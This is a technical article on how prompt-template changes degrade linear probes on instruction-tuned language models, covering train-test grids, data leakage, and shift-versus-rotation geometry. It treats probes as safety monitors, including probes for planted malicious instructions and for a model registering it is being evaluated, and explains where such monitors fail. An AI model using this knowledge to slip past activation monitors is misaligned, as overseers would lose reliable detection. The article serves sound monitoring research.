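# Train and test prompt-template mismatch when evaluating classifiers on instruction-tuned language models

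## Probes, prompt templates and how transfer between templates is tested

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and predicts some property of that text, such as whether a statement is true or whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The language model stays fixed, and only the probe learns from labelled examples. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at a given point in its computation. Developers are interested in using them as monitors, because a probe adds very little computation when the model is already processing the text.

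People who build probes usually wrap hundreds or thousands of labelled training examples in the same fixed words, but the model's users phrase and lay out their text as they please. Prompt-template mismatch is the difference between the wrapping in a probe's training data and the wrapping in the text it later has to classify. A probe can score almost perfectly with one wrapping and much worse with another, and testing with a single wrapping does not reveal this.

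### One statement in three prompts

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made statements like "The city of Paris is in France" by filling city and country names into one sentence pattern, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. A researcher can show a model such a statement alone, with a question before it, or inside a chat turn, between the markers that open and close the user's message. For the question format, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?", followed by the statement on a new line and the cue "Answer:".

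The fixed part of each version is a prompt template, a text with a slot for each example. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, similarly define an instruction template as a string with placeholders for the inputs, and point out that one task can have very many templates. Other studies use the terms "wrapper", "framing" or "format". The bare version also counts as a template, with no fixed text.

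Chat markers come from the training that turns a base model, which learns to continue text, into an instruction-tuned model. This further training uses requests written as instructions or chat messages in a fixed layout. The layout, called the chat template, consists of special tokens and role tags that mark the system, user and assistant turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the model still processes the conversation as one sequence of tokens, and that two models can use different markers even when both descend from the same base model, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do. Many chat templates can also append a generation prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's reply, so that the model answers the user's message instead of continuing it.

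Wording and chat markup can vary independently. The *chat templates* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a benchmarking tool, describes them as separate settings. A format sets the textual layout, and a chat template wraps the result in the model's conversation structure. The true/false question about Paris can therefore appear with or without role tags, and an experimenter who changes the wording and the markup at once cannot tell which caused a change in the results.

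Inside the model, the text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector and revises that vector layer by layer, using information from the tokens before it. An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model of Poulis and colleagues, there are 32 layers and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so even a prompt of twenty tokens yields several hundred candidate inputs for a probe. The experimenter has to choose a layer and a reading position, meaning the token or tokens whose activations go to the probe. (Pooling, which combines several tokens into one vector by mean or maximum, is the alternative to reading a single token.)

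Poulis and colleagues take the vector at the last token because it is the only position where the model has had access to the whole text. That token is the full stop after "France" in the bare prompt and the colon after "Answer" in the question prompt. With chat models, the last tokens often belong to the chat template, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses one of these closing template tokens, chosen by cross-validation. The statement and its label therefore stay the same across the three prompts, but the vector representing the statement changes because it comes from a different token with different text before it.

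### Linear probes and their scores

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general definition. A model f processes an input x and produces an intermediate representation at layer l; a probe g maps that representation to a property z. Almost all the probes that matter here are linear. The commonest kind uses logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here h is the activation, w a vector of the same length, b a single number, and p the estimated probability that the example is positive (say, that the statement is true). Training picks the w and b that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. w is the probe direction, and w·h measures how far an activation lies along it. Poulis and colleagues leave out b and subtract the mean training activation μ from h first. This is the same probe with b set to −w·μ, so the zero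 point of the scale depends on the average activation in the training data, which includes the effect of the template.

Another way to get a direction needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new example is then θ·h. Marks and Tegmark argue for this difference of class means with a geometric example. In it, truth lies along one direction, and an unrelated feature that varies between statements lies along another, non-orthogonal direction. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps on data like the training data, but the tilted direction is no longer the direction of truth. When the test data come from the training distribution, Marks and Tegmark apply a similar correction by multiplying θ by the inverse of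 the within-class covariance matrix. On other datasets they use plain θ.

Two measures of performance recur in this literature, and a change of template can affect them very differently. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones the scores 0.5, −0.8 and −1.6. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance level is 0.5, and a value below that means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

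Accuracy needs a threshold, the score above which the probe flags an example. With the threshold at 0, which corresponds to p = 0.5, this probe flags four statements as true and is wrong about one, so its accuracy is 5/6. If another template adds 2 to every score, the order doesn't change and AUROC is still 0.89, but all six scores lie above 0, so the probe flags everything and accuracy drops to 1/2. If the template instead flips the sign of every score, AUROC falls to 1/9. A new threshold fixes the shift, but the sign flip requires a new direction, or at least the knowledge that the old one now points the wrong way. Measuring only AUROC would miss the shift, which matters for any monitor that runs with a threshold set in advance.

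A probe is one of several ways to get a label out of a language model. Fine-tuning a classifier instead changes the model's own weights, so the activations adapt to the task. Belinkov mentions unrestricted, dedicated models of this kind as a possible upper bound for judging a probe. Another way is to ask the model for the label. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compares probing and asking on five models that review code. On held-out examples from the probes' training distribution, the probes' accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77, while the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no answers was 0.49 to 0.52.

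Comparisons between probes and a prompted baseline also depend on the template, because the baseline's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. For the prompted baseline in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the researchers wrote four templates and kept, for each model, the one with the best average AUROC on development data. They warn that the choice of template can matter a great deal, especially for smaller models.

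### The train-test grid

To measure transfer between templates, an experimenter divides the statements into a training set and a test set, puts every statement into every template, runs the model, and stores the activations at the chosen layer and reading position. The experimenter then trains one probe per template, using only the training statements, and scores every probe on the test statements under every template. With k templates, this gives a k × k grid of scores, where S(i, j) is the score of the probe trained on template i and tested on template j.

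*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests probe transfer across a grid of sixteen cells, which combine four prompting conditions, two fine-tuning protocols and two values of a further setting. Each model is fine-tuned around one of five hidden concepts, and the probe has to name the concept, so chance accuracy is 20%. The experimenters train a probe in each cell and test it in every other cell, at each of four layers. They reasonably take high scores in the other cells as evidence that the probe does not depend on peculiarities of a single condition. A low score would be harder to interpret, because two cells can differ in their fine-tuning as well as their prompts. Only pairs that share the fine-tuning settings isolate the effect of the prompt.

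The grid below is a small example with invented numbers. It uses the three prompts for the Paris statement.

| Trained on | Tested on bare | Tested on question | Tested on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Question | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Chat | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The other two templates | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

*Invented AUROC values.*

The diagonal entries (0.96, 0.97, 0.74) are scores for probes trained and tested on the same template, which are the scores most papers report. The off-diagonal entries in the first three rows show transfer between templates, which can be better in one direction than the other. The probe trained on the question template does fairly well on bare statements (0.88), but the probe trained on bare statements does poorly on questions (0.70).

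The template gap is a probe's score on its training template minus its score on another template, S(i, i) − S(i, j). For the bare probe, the gap is 0.96 − 0.70 = 0.26 on both the question and chat templates. Comparing scores within each column shows that these equal gaps have different causes. A probe trained on the question template scores 0.97 there, so a linear probe can recover the label, but the bare probe misses it. A probe trained on the chat template scores only 0.74 there, so the bare probe, at 0.70, does nearly as well as a linear probe of this kind can.

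This is the use of the retrained probe, a probe trained on the test template itself. In a full grid it is the diagonal entry of the column, S(j, j), and it splits the template gap into two parts:

S(i, i) − S(i, j) = [S(i, i) − S(j, j)] + [S(j, j) − S(i, j)]

The first bracket is the difference in how well a linear probe can recover the label under the two templates. The second is how much worse the original probe does on the test template than a new probe trained on that template. For the bare probe, the sum is −0.01 + 0.27 on questions and 0.22 + 0.04 on chat. Only the 0.27 is strictly a failure of transfer, and more varied training data might fix it. Changing the training template would do little to reduce the 0.22, though using another layer or reading position might. The gap can also be negative, as it is for the chat probe, which scores higher on questions (0.79) than on its own template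 (0.74). Its score on questions is still 0.18 below what a linear probe can reach there, which the gap alone doesn't show.

To test transfer between tasks, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list of two cities, and tested it on statements with lists of five. It scored 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was available and the first probe had learned the wrong direction. Marks and Tegmark make the same comparison using logistic regression trained on the test set, which they call an oracle baseline.

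However, a high score for the retrained probe is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe on questions whose accompanying passage contradicts what the model remembers, then applied it to a setting in which a model splits a biography into single claims and sometimes corrects a date it should have copied. Probes trained directly on those claims distinguished corrections from copies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. They also reached 1.00 on a control comparison in which the only difference was the version of the biography the model had received. When a linear probe can separate almost any two groups of examples, the retrained probe's score is an upper bound and gives little evidence of what the probe has found.

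Chance scores can also vary widely. In the same experiment, random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on the correction-or-copy contrast at the last layer. The examples were few (108 corrections and 62 copies) and highly structured, and any fixed direction will separate such a set to some degree, scoring either above or below 0.5. On data like these, an off-diagonal entry of 0.80 might be due to chance, even though chance scores still average 0.5.

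The bottom row of the invented grid comes from leave-one-template-out testing. The experimenter trains a single probe on pooled data from all templates but one, tests it on the remaining, held-out template, and repeats this for every template. This gives one number per column, which is more useful in practice than the individual entries because it estimates how well a probe trained on all the available templates will do on a new one. Pooling also multiplies the number of training examples, so a fair comparison with the grid's single-template rows holds that number constant.

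*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) tests transfer between templates outside probing, using a network that writes explanations of computer-generated proofs. The data have four templates per category. When the network was trained on three templates and tested on the fourth, its soundness score averaged 82.4% over all four rotations, compared with 90.0% on templates it had seen in training. The drop ranged from 3 points in the easiest category to 11 in the hardest.

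Published designs that resemble this one can be less strict. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests probes that detect malicious instructions planted in the material a computer-use agent works with. The planted text uses five templates in three positions, and each test holds out one of the fifteen combinations, giving fifteen tests per attack surface. The held-out template still occurs in training at the other two positions, so the probe never faces new wording. Even so, the scores varied widely. On one of the two text surfaces, the mean AUROC was 0.787, but the lowest of the fifteen values was 0.233, which means the probe's ranking was clearly reversed on that test. The mean alone would not reveal this.

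### Holding out examples as well as templates

All of this assumes that the probe has not been trained on the test statements. A linear probe on Llama's activations has 4,096 weights, and Poulis and colleagues train on 1,116 statements about cities and test on another 478. With more weights than training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so its score on its training statements means very little. Belinkov describes a well-known check for this kind of memorisation, Hewitt and Liang's control task. The experimenter trains the same probe again on randomised labels and subtracts that score from the original.

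Templates make memorisation easier to overlook because they produce copies of each statement. Putting 1,594 statements into three templates gives a dataset of 4,782 rows. Researchers usually then shuffle the rows and set a fifth aside for testing. For each test row, the chance that the training set contains the same statement in at least one of the other two templates is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. With ten templates it is practically certain. The random split also leaves about four fifths of every template's rows in the training set, however many templates there are. The test score is therefore an average over templates the probe was trained on and doesn't measure how well the probe works on a new one.

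Splitting by statement keeps other versions of the test statements out of training, but the probe has still trained on every template. If the split is by template instead, the wording is new but the statements are not. A proper test of transfer holds out both, by training on one set of statements in the training templates and testing on the other statements in the held-out template. The two remaining blocks of data, new statements in the training templates and training statements in the held-out template, are also worth scoring, because comparing the results separates the drop in performance due to new content from the drop due to new wording.

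In an experiment Yen reports, each example had two versions, one with a conflict between passage and memory and one without. A random split by row often put one version in training and the other in testing, so the test row was a near-copy of a training row with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. In a template experiment, the versions of an example share a label, so the same mistake would inflate the score, and an inflated score is much less likely to arouse suspicion than one below chance.

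The leak does not always matter. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) evaluates probes that detect corrupted reasoning, first with an ordinary cross-validation split and then with all variants of a problem kept in one fold. The two estimates agreed to within 0.003 AUROC for all five models. The grouped split is still worth running, because it takes almost no extra effort and was needed to show that the ordinary split was harmless in this case.

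Conventions for testing transfer between datasets can confound tests of transfer between templates. Marks and Tegmark test a probe on the held-out 20% of statements from its own dataset, but on all the statements from any other dataset. This is reasonable when the datasets have different content, but in a grid of templates every column contains the same statements, so a full column would include those the probe was trained on. They also apply their covariance correction only when testing a probe on its own dataset. Under that convention, a template gap would reflect a change of probe as well as a change of template.

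Choices made before the final test also count as training. Experimenters commonly try many layers, reading positions and penalty strengths and keep the best combination. If they pick the layer where transfer to the chat template looks best, they have used that template to build the probe, and it is no longer held out.

Some probes need a slightly different design because the template itself carries the label. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. The two classes are tasks framed as a test and tasks framed as ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, crossed them to get 36 pairs, and used byte-identical task text in every pair. The direction for each pair is the difference between the mean activations under its two framings. The task items are split into four separate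 blocks, so directions from the same framings on different items can be compared with directions from different framings. The blocks are needed to tell how much of a disagreement between two directions comes from the wording and how much from the sample of tasks.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tunes whole language models to give stable answers when prompts are rephrased. The work involves no probes, but the same design question applies, and its splits show what each kind of held-out data can isolate. It uses 48 training datasets and 11 test datasets, each with 4 to 15 human-written templates. The validation split keeps the training tasks and their templates but holds out examples, so it measures how well the model handles new inputs in familiar wording. The test split contains tasks that never occur in training, with their own templates and examples.

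A template can change the task, so Sadrieh had to take care to keep the training and test tasks separate. One template turned HellaSwag, a test dataset about choosing the right continuation of a passage, into topic classification, which was among the training tasks. Sadrieh removed templates of this kind. The test split is therefore a demanding measure of generalisation, but it changes the task, the template and the examples together, so a difference between validation and test scores cannot be attributed to the wording alone. Isolating the effect of wording would require a third split with familiar tasks, new examples and new templates. The off-diagonal entries of a template grid provide this combination.

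## How a change of template shifts and rotates what a probe reads

A linear probe scores an activation by how far it lies along one direction, so a new template can harm the probe only by changing activations along that direction. The template may move all the scores up or down together, or it may change the distance between the scores of positive and negative examples. A simple model of the activations shows how much each change harms the probe and which measure of performance reveals it.

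### The score under a new template

Suppose that an example's activation under template T is

h = m_T + y·a_T + ε

where y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The vector m_T is the point halfway between the average positive activation and the average negative one. It contains whatever the template contributes to every example, such as the traces of a question or of a final colon. The label vector a_T runs from this midpoint to the average positive activation. The noise ε covers all other differences between examples, and the model assumes that it is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

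An experimenter trains a probe under template A. If the two classes are equally common, the best linear probe has its direction w along a_A and its threshold at the midpoint, so the score is w·(h − m_A). Let w have length 1. For an example in template B, substituting h = m_B + y·a_B + ε gives

score = w·(m_B − m_A) + y(w·a_B) + w·ε

Every example in template B has its score shifted by the same amount, δ = w·(m_B − m_A). The label then adds κ = w·a_B for positive examples and subtracts it for negative ones. Positive examples therefore score δ + κ on average and negative ones δ − κ, with a spread of σ around each average.

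AUROC depends only on the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example. In that difference δ cancels, which leaves a mean of 2κ and a standard deviation of σ√2. So

AUROC = Φ(√2·κ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Accuracy at the old threshold depends on both quantities:

accuracy = ½Φ((κ + δ)/σ) + ½Φ((κ − δ)/σ)

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applies the same relation between class separation and AUROC to a change of model. If fine-tuning only rotates the label vector by an angle θ, a probe from the original model keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. The argument also applies to templates, because the geometry doesn't depend on why the vector rotated.

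A change in the activations that is orthogonal to w does not affect the probe's score, so a new template can alter the activations a great deal and leave the score almost unchanged. But training on a single template does little to prevent a harmful shift. Because the template never varies in the training data, training does not penalize a probe whose direction happens to overlap with m_B − m_A.

An experimenter can measure both quantities by running the same balanced set of statements through the two templates. The average change in score is δ, and half the distance between the two class averages under template B is κ.

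### A worked example

Suppose the label vectors have length 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Under template A, positive examples score 2 on average and negative examples −2, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2.83) = 0.998 and an accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7%. The table shows this probe's results under several versions of template B.

| Change under template B | Average positive score | Average negative score | AUROC | Accuracy at old threshold | AUROC of retrained probe |
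|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Shift of 3 along w | 5 | 1 | 0.998 | 57.9% | 0.998 |
| Rotation to cosine 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.856 | 77.3% | 0.998 |
| Rotation to cosine −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.198 | 27.4% | 0.998 |
| Label vector shortened to 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.856 | 77.3% | 0.856 |

*Values calculated from the model above.*

The shift of 3 puts the average negative example above the threshold, so the probe flags 84% of the negatives. The shift doesn't change how well the probe ranks examples within template B. But a monitor usually receives text in many layouts at once and has to rank it all on one scale. If half the examples come from each template, the pooled AUROC is 0.939. The loss comes from pairs with a positive example in template A, scoring 2 on average, and a negative one in template B, scoring 1 on average. The probe ranks only 76%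 of these pairs correctly. A train-test grid scored by AUROC would not show this problem because each cell contains only one test template.

Thresholds do fail like this in practice, though rarely so cleanly. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because those received lower scores. AUROC on OR-Bench was also lower, at 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, so there was more than a shift involved. (The test changed the whole dataset and not just the wrapping.)

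In the rotation rows, the label vector changes direction but keeps its length. A retrained probe can use the vector's full length, but the old probe uses only the component along w. When the cosine between the vector and w is 0.375 (an angle of about 68 degrees), that component is 0.75 instead of 2. When the cosine is −0.3, the component is negative, and the old probe usually ranks negative examples above positive ones.

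Moderate rotation barely changes AUROC when the classes start far apart. In this example, rotating by 30 degrees lowers it from 0.998 to 0.993, and rotating by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.977. Tsatsos's results are consistent with this. Across four model families, distillation or instruction tuning rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027 in either direction. On the distilled models, the probe kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the cosine. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the probe's score.

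If the experimenter tests only the old probe, the last row of the table looks identical to the first rotation row. In the last row, the label vector still points along w but is shorter, which means the template has weakened the signal itself. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases only by the retrained probe's score.

### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

The length of the label vector matters as much as its direction. If its length is 20 under template B instead of 2, and its cosine with w is only 0.1, then κ is again 2 and the AUROC is again 0.998, even though the two directions are almost at right angles. A probe can therefore still separate classes that are far apart after a rotation that would make it fail on classes that are closer together.

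A change of template can also rotate the probe by changing the noise, because logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from other features, as in Marks and Tegmark's geometric example. For example, if two class means in two dimensions differ only along the horizontal axis, and the noise in the two dimensions has a correlation of 0.8, the best probe tilts away from the horizontal. Under a second template with the same class means but uncorrelated noise, the best probe is exactly horizontal. The cosine between the two probes is 0.78, even though the label vector is the same under both templates.

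For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used class means instead of probe weights to build directions for steering a model. The scale of the activations can also distort cosines. Tsatsos found that cosines between mean-difference directions in raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the data for a single model, because a few very large coordinates dominated them. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gave much steadier results. A cosine between two probe directions is therefore only indirect evidence of what a template does, which the transfer score measures directly.

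The model also leaves out the possibility that a template shifts different statements by different amounts. For example, a question about correctness might affect equations more than sentences about cities. Such differences act as extra noise along w and lower AUROC even when the average shift is zero.

### Truth probes with and without a question

Poulis and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how an instruction changes a truth probe. They tested four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, on nine tasks. In every task the text states something and the label is whether the statement is correct. The tasks differ in how much work the model has to do to find out:

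| Group | Tasks | Example of a task in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Factual retrieval | One fact; one negated fact; two facts joined by "and" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Factual counting | Counting the cities in a given country, in lists of two or five; counting for two countries in lists of six | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| Arithmetic | Equations with one, two or three operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |

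The main comparison is between the bare statement and a prompt that places the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task, template and layer. They compared the probes by the cosine between their directions and by the AUROC of a probe trained in one setting and tested on data from another.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the bare and the instructed direction was low in the early and middle layers for all tasks. The two directions were almost orthogonal for factual retrieval, but became more similar in the last layers for counting and arithmetic. Prompts with differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions, though. For example, one asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, and another asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement's truthfulness. This alignment shows that the low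 cosines aren't simply a result of training two probes in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Transfer losses were uneven and did not track the cosine similarity between directions. Probes trained on bare arithmetic statements did worse on the instructed prompt but did not collapse. Their largest loss was for one-operation equations at layer 12, where even the score on the training template was only about 0.65. Probes for single facts and negated facts lost a lot at some layers and much less at others, despite nearly orthogonal directions. The counting probes had a large gap throughout, even though their directions were more similar in the last layers. Differences in signal strength could explain this mismatch. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in activations for single facts but only about 1% for the two harder counting tasks, so the factual probes had far more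 separation to lose.

Part of the counting gap may also be unrelated to direction. Poulis and colleagues compare a bare-prompt probe's score on its own template with its score on the instructed one, but in some cases the instruction lowered the best score that even a retrained probe reached. It also made the truth direction appear at later layers, most clearly in the task with lists of two cities.

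The clearest reversal in these experiments came from rewording the statement itself. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, so it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. By the middle layers it transferred well. To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues separated two components of the activations, one that follows truth in all sentences and one that changes sign when the sentence contains "not". Call them g and p. If they are perpendicular, the label vector is g + p for affirmative sentences and g − p for negated ones, and the cosine between the two is

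(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

At layer 7, g explained about 0.10 of the variance related to truth and p about 0.38. Taking these shares as the squared lengths gives a cosine of roughly −0.6. At layer 12 both shares were about 0.33, which gives a cosine of 0. In later layers g had the larger share and the cosine became positive. A template gap measured at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the gap at another.

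Instructions sometimes helped probes transfer between tasks. In the bare format, a probe trained on one-operation equations and tested on factual retrieval reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, while a probe trained on two-operation equations did poorly. With an instruction in both training and testing, the first probe's mean rose to 1.0 and the second's to 0.96. Probes trained on three-operation equations also improved, except with "Is the following correct?", where a probe barely recovered the label even on its own task (0.59). In the Gemma models, the gain was clearest for probes trained on counting and tested on factual retrieval. No instruction made probes transfer well to the counting tasks. These results show that a template can make the truth directions of several tasks more alike while moving them all away from the directions in bare text. A probe that generalises well across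 tasks may therefore still fail on a new template.

Adding a question also adds tokens and changes the last token, which these probes read. Poulis and colleagues controlled for both. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop, to match the end of the bare statement, hardly changed the direction in the layers where truth is readable. Removing the word "Answer" had a much larger effect. With only the question in front of the statement, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements.

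Two other controls kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with text of the same length, either the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." In most layers, both gave directions with a low cosine to the direction for bare statements, though not as low as with a real question. Transfer between tasks was about the same as for bare statements. Much of the rotation therefore seems to come from the answer cue after the statement rather than from the instruction. A request to judge the statement adds to the rotation, and transfer from arithmetic to facts improved only with such a request.

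### Is the label information still there?

A probe's score can drop under a new template for three reasons. The activations may lack the label information. They may contain it along a direction that the old probe does not read. Or the template may have changed the model's own state or answer, so that the old label no longer describes what happened in the model.

Training a new probe on the altered text tests whether information is missing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, with over 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. They used four datasets of true and false statements or question-answer pairs. They tried to preserve the meaning of the text while adding typing errors or stray punctuation, changing the word order to sound like Yoda, or translating it into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which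 reverses their truth value. For each altered dataset, they trained and tested a linear probe and a small neural network on activations at the final token, and separately asked the model whether the text was correct.

To compare the alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues calculated the average perplexity of each dataset, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. They took high perplexity as a sign that the text was unlike the training data. For the original OLMo model, whose training data is public, perplexity was lower when the word sequences occurred more often in that data (a correlation of −0.69). They then fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A steeper negative slope means that the ability to recover truth declines faster as perplexity rises.

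On simple true-or-false statements, all three methods started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then declined, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two trained probes and −0.64 for the model's own answers. The neural-network probe's slope was steepest on MMLU exam questions, at −1.76, compared with −0.77 on OpenBookQA and about −0.47 on TruthfulQA. Among the models, Llama-3.1-70B had the steepest decline on the simple statements (−1.53) and Gemma-3-4B the shallowest (−0.07). Haller and colleagues call the slope standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the numbers are best used only to compare cases. A flat slope can also come from a probe that was poor to begin with, so Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B, which started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

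AUROC also declined on the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. It was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it fell at least as steeply (a slope of −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions). Perplexity didn't fully explain the decline, because translation barely raised perplexity but reduced AUROC more than the other changes did.

These results show that a change of surface form can weaken the label signal itself, as in the last row of the worked example. They are less conclusive about whether the model still represents which statements are true. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so another layer or token may have held some of the information. Several typing errors in a short sentence may also damage the name that the statement is about. A change of template is probably a milder disturbance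 than these alterations, because it changes only the text around the statement.

Negation gives the clearest example of a label that is still available but lies along a different direction from the one the original probe learned. When Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, AUROC stayed the same. In the early layers of the model that Poulis and colleagues studied, a probe trained on affirmative statements got the negated ones almost entirely backwards.

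Changing the prompt around a fixed text can also weaken the signal. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten detailed ones for each dataset. A minimal prompt for a film review might append "All in all, the film was", while a detailed one asks for the sentiment and lists the permitted labels. They trained a new classifier for every prompt and layer to predict the correct label from the activations.

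The first version of the paper, from February 2026, described the effect of minimal prompts on the model's internal representations as marginal. The later version, which covers more models and datasets, reports that minimal prompts make labels harder to recover, especially in complex tasks. Differences were small for the sentiment of reviews and the topic of news articles. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was about 10% lower on average with minimal prompts and varied more from prompt to prompt. A possible reason is that sentiment is largely a property of the text, whereas the model has to work out the letter of the correct option and is less likely to do so with a minimal prompt.

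Pecher and colleagues call this a linear probe analysis, but their classifier is a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. They first tried a linear classifier based on ridge regression, but it did worse than random guessing in the later layers, which they attribute to a non-linear relation between activations and labels. That can't be the whole explanation, since a linear classifier that finds no usable signal should score about as well as guessing. The support vector machine's results show that a particular linear probe can miss information that is present. A low score from a retrained linear probe is therefore evidence only that the information is missing in linear form.

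The model's written answers varied far more than its activations did. In the first version's results for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the written output contained the correct sentiment label 4% of the time with minimal prompts and 73% with detailed ones. With minimal prompts, the models often continued the review instead of classifying it. Much of the apparent failure was therefore in the output, so using the written answers to measure what the model had computed would greatly overstate the effect of the prompt.

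### When the template changes the label

Some labels depend only on the text, such as whether a statement that Paris is in France is true, and changing the template doesn't affect them. Others describe what the model does, such as whether it will answer correctly, comply with an instruction or refuse a request. A new template can change this behavior, and some of the labels collected under the old template are then wrong.

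The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose the model's behaviour changes in a fraction f of the examples, equally often in both directions, and the experimenter keeps the old labels. If the probe's AUROC for the new behaviour is A, the measured value is

½ + (1 − 2f)(A − ½)

With A = 0.998 and f = 0.2, the measured AUROC is 0.80, although the probe reads the model's state almost perfectly. Retraining doesn't reveal the mistake, because a new probe tested against the same outdated labels would also score about 0.80. The experimenter would then conclude that the template had removed the information.

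Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) studied a label of this kind in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* They asked chat models to carry out tasks, such as writing a résumé, while following simple instructions, such as including or avoiding certain keywords. A program checked whether each response complied, and they trained a linear probe to predict compliance from the model's activations. The main dataset paired each of five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks.

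At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks, depending on the model. On a type of instruction absent from training, they scored 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, so they had not found a general signal of compliance. Training on 25 types of instruction with 20 tasks each did not help.

Heo and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt, before the model responded. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in the four models, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral-7B. Adding random directions lowered it. This supports a causal role for the direction, although the gains are modest and the direction came from a probe trained on the same prompts.

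To find out what the direction represents, they took 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords and changed each in three ways: swapping the task for one with a different perplexity (a measure of familiarity), making the instruction easier, or rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning. For each prompt and type of change, they averaged the activations of five variants, subtracted the activation of the original prompt, and compared the difference with the probe direction. In both Llama-2 models tested, rephrasing moved the activations along the direction more consistently than the other two changes did.

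In terms of the model above, rephrasing produced a nonzero δ. One explanation is that the probe partly detects wording, and the shift is an error that subtracting the new template's average activation might correct. The other is that rephrasing makes the model more or less likely to comply, in which case the probe's score should change and the correction would erase a true signal. Heo and colleagues favour the second explanation and argue that it explains why prompt engineering works. Their comparison of directions can't show which explanation is correct, because it uses only activations, not the responses to the rephrased prompts. To find out, one would need to generate those responses, run the same compliance checks on them, and see whether the probe's scores rise for the wordings that the model follows more often.

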